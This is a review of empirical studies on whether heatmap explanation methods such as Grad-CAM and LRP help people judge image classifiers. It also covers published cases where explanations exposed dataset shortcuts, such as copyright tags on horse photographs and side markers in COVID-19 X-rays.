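Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants whether a network's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the other four each saw one type of explanation. Two of these four saw heatmaps, one group from Grad-CAM and the other from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small region sufficient for the prediction. The third saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The fourth saw a map that marked the most conspicuous object without using the classifier.

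Each participant judged 30 photographs, either from ImageNet or of 120 dog breeds. The network was wrong about two-thirds of the images in each set, half of these because of adversarial changes. The table gives the average percentage of correct judgements.

| What participants saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
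| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap, but people shown similar images did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people shown extremal perturbation or similar images did significantly worse than those shown only the model's confidence. Anyone who rejected every dog label would have scored about 67%, so all five groups accepted too many wrong labels.

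Grad-CAM looks better if one leaves out the adversarial images and weights the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, the network alone, accepting only labels above a confidence threshold, then reached 80.8%. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. But the object map, which contains no information about the network, also improved on the network alone by at least about six points. Its users rejected labels more often, which helped them catch errors.

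Eleven machine learning researchers did a similar test. The five with Grad-CAM averaged 68.0% and the six with similar images averaged 76.7%, but these groups are too small to show much.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that people who saw explanations tended to accept more of the network's labels, except in the group with the object map. With adversarial pictures of dogs, explanations tended to make people accept wrong labels, which is known as overreliance. Nguyen and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues, who found a similar result with text.

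*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied the same problem with 950 participants in 19 experiments. It tested Grad-CAM, two methods that compare an image with typical patches from the training set, and BagNet, a network that scores small patches of the image separately. BagNet produces a heatmap for each class, and the heatmap's values add up to the class score.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes, without the class names. They chose the class they thought was correct and, separately, the one they thought the network had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on each of these two questions. The table shows the results for photographs of birds.

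| | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| Found the correct class when the network was right | 71.2% | 45.6% |
| Found the correct class when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Found the network's choice when it was right | 69.2% | 50.4% |
| Found the network's choice when it was wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% |

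People shown Grad-CAM maps believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. When the network was wrong, they could identify its choice about half the time but were no better than chance at identifying the correct class. The maps therefore gave them some information about the network's choice but little that would help them correct it.

Kim and colleagues describe the belief in wrong predictions as confirmation bias. Their experiments had no group without explanations, so they don't establish that the heatmaps caused it. The researchers left that group out because, without explanations or class names, participants would have had no basis for their answers. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers. That objection applies less to the task of choosing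 among four classes, which has a right answer.

Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Can people predict what a network will do?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured whether people learn how a network behaves from explanations. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images. The new images came without explanations, so participants could not simply read the answer off the map.

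The study had 1,150 participants from Mechanical Turk, of whom about 720 passed the checks, or roughly 30 for each condition in each of three tasks. One group saw no explanations. Another saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the network, to check whether any coloured map would make people pay more attention. The researchers calculated

usefulness = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

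so a value above 1 means that the explanations helped.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
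| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The first task, like the LIME experiment, used a network that relied on the background. In the last session, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the network's answers correctly 84.1% of the time, against 62.9% for people without explanations. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all significantly improved people's predictions. This task provides much stronger evidence than the original experiment did that heatmaps can reveal when a network relies on the background, although Colin and colleagues did not test LIME.

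For leaves, the significant improvements came from gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. These methods score single pixels, which may have helped because the differences were in fine details such as veins and edges. For foxes, where the network was wrong on half the images shown, no method helped.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not which properties of those parts matter. For example, a map can highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their shape, colour or size matters. To test this explanation, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps tended to be less useful when the regions were more similar, and the foxes' regions were very similar. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the three tasks also differed in the network, the images and what people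 already knew.

A method's score in a deletion test did not predict its usefulness, and the relation may even have been slightly negative. Tests of overlap between highlights and objects are no better at predicting usefulness. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the correlations between overlap scores and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. Faithfulness still matters, because an explanation that is easy to use but wrong about the model can mislead people.

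### Signs and totals

None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing signs or of showing scores that add up to the prediction. An experiment could do so by giving separate groups the same attribution in different forms. One group would see signed scores and their total, another the signed scores alone, and a third only the magnitudes.

BagNet provides the closest test of whether people can use totals, because the network always chooses the class whose heatmap has the largest sum. For birds, people identified that class only 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. They did better with Grad-CAM, whose maps have no meaningful total. However, people had to estimate BagNet's sums from colours, which is hard when several maps look alike. Printing the four totals would have made the task trivial. The comparison with Grad-CAM is also limited because the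 two methods explained different networks.

The comparison by Colin and colleagues is no more decisive. Integrated gradients has an exact total, but it did worse than Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves and about equally well on leaves. Its maps are also much more finely detailed than Grad-CAM's, so the total may not be the cause of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues left integrated gradients and SHAP out of their main experiment because, in a pilot study, the maps had looked too noisy to be useful.

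In the newsgroup experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues showed the sign of each word's weight by colouring the word according to the class it supported. But participants didn't need to know which class "Posting" supported to see that it is irrelevant to religion.

### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

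Nineteen of the 25 practitioners counted a difference in sign as a disagreement. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards the denial of a loan in one explanation and against it in another. Twenty-four said that the sizes of the scores are not comparable between methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. This shows that practitioners pay attention to signs, but it does not show that signs lead them to better decisions.

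Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. For example, sign agreement is

number of features in both top-k lists with the same sign / k

and a stricter version also requires the same rank. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news articles and photographs. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the strict measure, so they matched on fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, the ranks that LIME and KernelSHAP gave to superpixels had a correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad for single pixels was 0.001.

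Some of this disagreement is harmless. On the COMPAS data about defendants, gradient maps agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. To see why, suppose a linear model raises a credit score by 2 for each unit of income above the average, and an applicant's income is one unit below it. The gradient and SmoothGrad both give income +2, because more income would raise the score. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with an average baseline give −2, because this applicant's income lowers the score. Both answers are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the applicant wants to know how to improve the score or why it is low.

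Few practitioners seem to choose in this way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for a network trained on the COMPAS data. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they could choose one explanation or answer that it depends. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of the responses about how they decided, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

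*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Users would then have fewer conflicts to resolve, but agreement that comes from training is not evidence that either explanation is faithful.

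## Reports from practice: faulty datasets and medical images

In the best-documented reports from practice, an explanation drew attention to a suspicious cue, and a second test confirmed that the model relied on it. These reports show that explanation methods can help find real faults. Even a large number of them wouldn't show how many faults the methods missed or how many false alarms they raised, because researchers seldom publish inspections that uncovered no fault.

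### Doctors, nurses and an image search

For their paper on Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images of each from a popular search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy in a later test. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted mainly faces and hair. The network had also labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors.

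These errors came from the training images. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor images and women in 93% of the nurse images. Labeling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be correct for 85.5% of such images. If each profession had equal numbers of men and women, it would be correct for only half.

The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set but kept the number of images per class the same. The retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set. In the examples they show, its maps marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 82% and the 90% come from the same test set, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

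The image counts and the pattern of errors are stronger evidence than the maps. A bright patch on a face could mean that the network used gender, age or a surgical cap. Colin and colleagues suspected this same limitation in their experiment with foxes. Comparing the error rates for men and women would have revealed the fault without any heatmap, but someone would first have had to think of doing so.

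### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault in PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. The paper compares a deep network pretrained on ImageNet with a classifier that uses Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the edge patterns in several areas of an image and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The two classifiers had almost the same average precision on horses, 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher-vector classifier.

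The LRP maps marked the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher-vector classifier they marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. The researchers then edited pictures and confirmed, without relying on LRP, that the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse.

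Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand language but was reading the faces of the people who questioned him (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

The tag can't account for all of the classifier's success, because most horse pictures didn't have one. In some pictures without the tag, the maps marked hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the older classifier learned the tag easily because it keeps separate summaries for different areas of the image. The deep network had an advantage because it had already learned from ImageNet what horses and zebras look like.

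The deep network's map is weaker evidence than it seems that the network doesn't rely on the tag. The researchers used LRP with α = 2 and β = −1, a setting that Sixt and colleagues later found to give similar maps whatever the class. Better evidence is that removing the tag left the network's output almost unchanged.

Negative relevance was useful for pictures of boats, which the Fisher-vector classifier recognised by the water in the lower part of the image. On the signed map, boats and people that hid the water had negative relevance, meaning that they lowered the score for "boat", even though almost a third of the boat pictures included a person. A highlight map would have left these areas dark, and a viewer could have concluded that the classifier ignored them.

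### Sorting the maps into groups

Few people have time to inspect thousands of heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps so that a person has to look at only a few groups. It has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 squares, by adding up the relevance in each square.
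3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Use the pattern of links to estimate how many groups there are, and show them to a person.

The fourth step uses the matrix

L = D − W

where W records the links between maps and D lists the total strength of each map's links on its diagonal. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of completely separate groups. For example, four maps linked in two pairs give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link with a strength of 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second still points to two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of this matrix.

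SpRAy found four strategies in the Fisher-vector classifier's maps for horses. One detected the horse and rider, and another detected hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two relied on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. Clustering the photographs themselves instead of the maps gave only one main group, so it would not have exposed the tag.

The method also revealed a fault in the deep network. The network needs square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

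The researchers, who were experts on the method, had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this fault. Published cases rarely include evidence of such a miss.

SpRAy probably works best for cues that stay in one place, because it compares maps square by square. A tag that appeared in a different place in each picture would produce less similar maps. A person must also decide which groups are faults, since a hurdle may be a reasonable clue to a horse in some uses and misleading in others. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes a later method, Class Artifact Compensation, that tries to correct a trained model after someone has found the cue.

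### Labelling and sampling faults in tissue images

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020), Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in microscope images of skin, breast and lung tissue. They used LRP to study three faults that can occur in datasets of such images.

| Fault | How it arose in the study | What the maps showed |
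|---|---|---|
| The label describes only the central cell | An existing set of 2,116 breast images had such labels | Relevance concentrated in the centre |
| An irrelevant mark appears in only one class | The researchers put a coloured square, 5 pixels wide, in a corner of every cancer image | Relevance on the square |
| A type of tissue is missing | The researchers left dead tissue out of the training data | Dead tissue often marked as cancer |

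All three could go undetected in ordinary test scores. With the coloured square, the network reached 100% accuracy because the test images contained the same square. The network trained on centred cells did well on centred test images but sometimes missed cancer away from the centre of the image.

For the first and third faults, Hägele and colleagues compared the faulty network with a corrected one. Training on random crops of the breast images spread the relevance more evenly and improved the area under the ROC curve (AUC) by 5%. The AUC is 1 if a score separates two groups perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. For dead tissue, the faulty network's average relevance was positive in half of the regions they examined, while a network trained on all types of tissue told the dead tissue from cancer.

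The researchers knew about every fault before they looked at the maps, so the study resembles the earlier tests with planted signals. The study shows that a map can make a fault visible in a single image, even without a label, but not that a pathologist who suspected nothing would notice it.

In a separate check, a pathologist labelled about 8,500 individual cells, and the researchers tested whether cancer cells had more positive relevance than other structures. The AUC was clearly above chance for all three tissue types. The skin results were weaker because immune cells inside the tumour also received some positive relevance in two of the five test images. Without those two images, the AUC was 94%.

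This could mean that the network had learned to associate immune cells with cancer, which Hägele and colleagues consider a realistic risk if the two often occur together. It could also mean that LRP assigned relevance to the wrong cells. The researchers don't report altering the immune cells to find out which explanation is right.

#### What negative relevance added

The signs of the relevance scores were most useful when Hägele and colleagues compared two ways of training the network for skin tissue. Cancer appeared in half of the images in each training batch for the first network and in 80% for the second. Overall accuracy was similar, but the second network found more of the cancer images and raised more false alarms. Its map was almost entirely positive, while the first network's map contained both positive and negative relevance. A highlight map would have hidden much of this difference.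 But the counts of missed cancers and false alarms had already shown that the network's behaviour changed, so the map mainly showed where in the tissue the change occurred.

The LRP rules also limited what the negative values could show. The researchers used the epsilon rule in the last layer and the positive-only setting α = 1, β = 0 in the convolutional layers. Negative relevance could therefore arise only in the last layer, from features that counted against cancer there. If one feature suppressed another in the convolutional layers, the map would not show that suppression as negative relevance.

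Sixt and colleagues applied a similar combination of rules to VGG-16 and got maps whose fine detail hardly depended on the class. If the same is true of these networks, the broad areas of positive and negative relevance are better evidence than the sharp outlines of individual cells.

Hägele and colleagues also made some use of relevance totals. A large piece of tissue consists of many small images, each with its own map. For their measurements, they scaled all the maps by one common maximum, because the sum of the relevance in each small image represents the evidence for cancer there. With ε set to 1, however, these sums are only approximate.

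#### Why they chose LRP over Grad-CAM

Hägele and colleagues compared LRP with Grad-CAM and with a map of the predicted probability for each small image. They preferred LRP because of its finer resolution, which matters when a cell or an artefact is smaller than one position in Grad-CAM's grid. They add that other fine-resolution methods should offer the same benefits. Several members of the team had helped develop LRP.

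In *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2023) weigh Grad-CAM's speed and simplicity against the wider applicability of methods that alter the input. These are sensible reasons for choosing a method, but they aren't evidence that its maps are faithful.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied the usual approach to see what such networks learned.

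The problem began with the training data, in which all 408 positive images came from a collection assembled from journal figures and websites, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, even in lettering, could reveal the label. When the researchers tested their networks on images from Spanish hospitals, their predictive performance fell by half. Simpler models did no better, and counting X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not help either.

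Heatmaps then helped to identify the cues. They sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the letters that label the left or right side of the body. Other maps marked arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. The poor results on Spanish images had already suggested a problem, which the maps helped to explain.

DeGrave and colleagues confirmed two of the cues by editing images. When they swapped the side markers between positive and negative X-rays, the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed in the expected direction, and significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

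They also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The generators changed the lungs, which shows that the X-rays contained real signs of disease, but they often changed the markers and borders too. The original networks reliably classified the altered images differently. This technique can reveal differences between the two sets of images that a heatmap misses, but a particular network may not use all of them.

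Testing at another hospital is not enough to rule out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patient position between positive and negative cases also occurred in the Spanish data, so a network could use it and still do well there. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

Some shortcuts have no specific location that a heatmap could mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks trained to detect particular image properties and found that sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays. It found no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Sharpness affects the whole image, so a heatmap for a network that uses it could highlight the lungs and look reasonable.

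### Agreement with a doctor's outline

Medical researchers often judge a heatmap by whether it marks the area that a doctor would examine. Poor agreement may be due to the network rather than the map. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a score of 6 for pneumonia, with 5 points from the left/right marker and 1 from the diseased part of the lung. A correct map puts five-sixths of the attribution outside the radiologist's outline of the diseased area. A map that marked only that area would match the outline perfectly but misrepresent the network.

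| | Network uses the diseased area | Network uses the side marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct map | Agrees with the radiologist | Disagrees with the radiologist |
| Map that always marks the diseased area | Agrees with the radiologist | Agrees with the radiologist |

Agreement alone therefore can't show whether both the network and the map are sound. One can find out by altering each region separately. In this example, removing the marker would lower the score by 5 and removing the signs of disease would lower it by 1, which would show that the disagreement came from the network.

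In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used LRP on a system with one network for segmentation and another for diagnosis. The maps marked areas that radiologists also considered potentially important, but experiments pointed to a bias in the database. If the segmentation network removes everything outside the lungs, the maps have little chance to mark anything there, so their agreement with radiologists is less impressive.

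*Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* offers even fewer examples as reassurance. It reports an accuracy of 90% for its system and 91.8% for a radiologist. The captions to its Grad-CAM figures state that the model focuses on relevant locations, but the figures show only one slice from a patient with another type of pneumonia and two slices with COVID-19. Three slices can't establish what the system usually relies on. A direct test of the claim would have been to cover the marked areas in many scans and compare the effect with that of covering equally large areas elsewhere.
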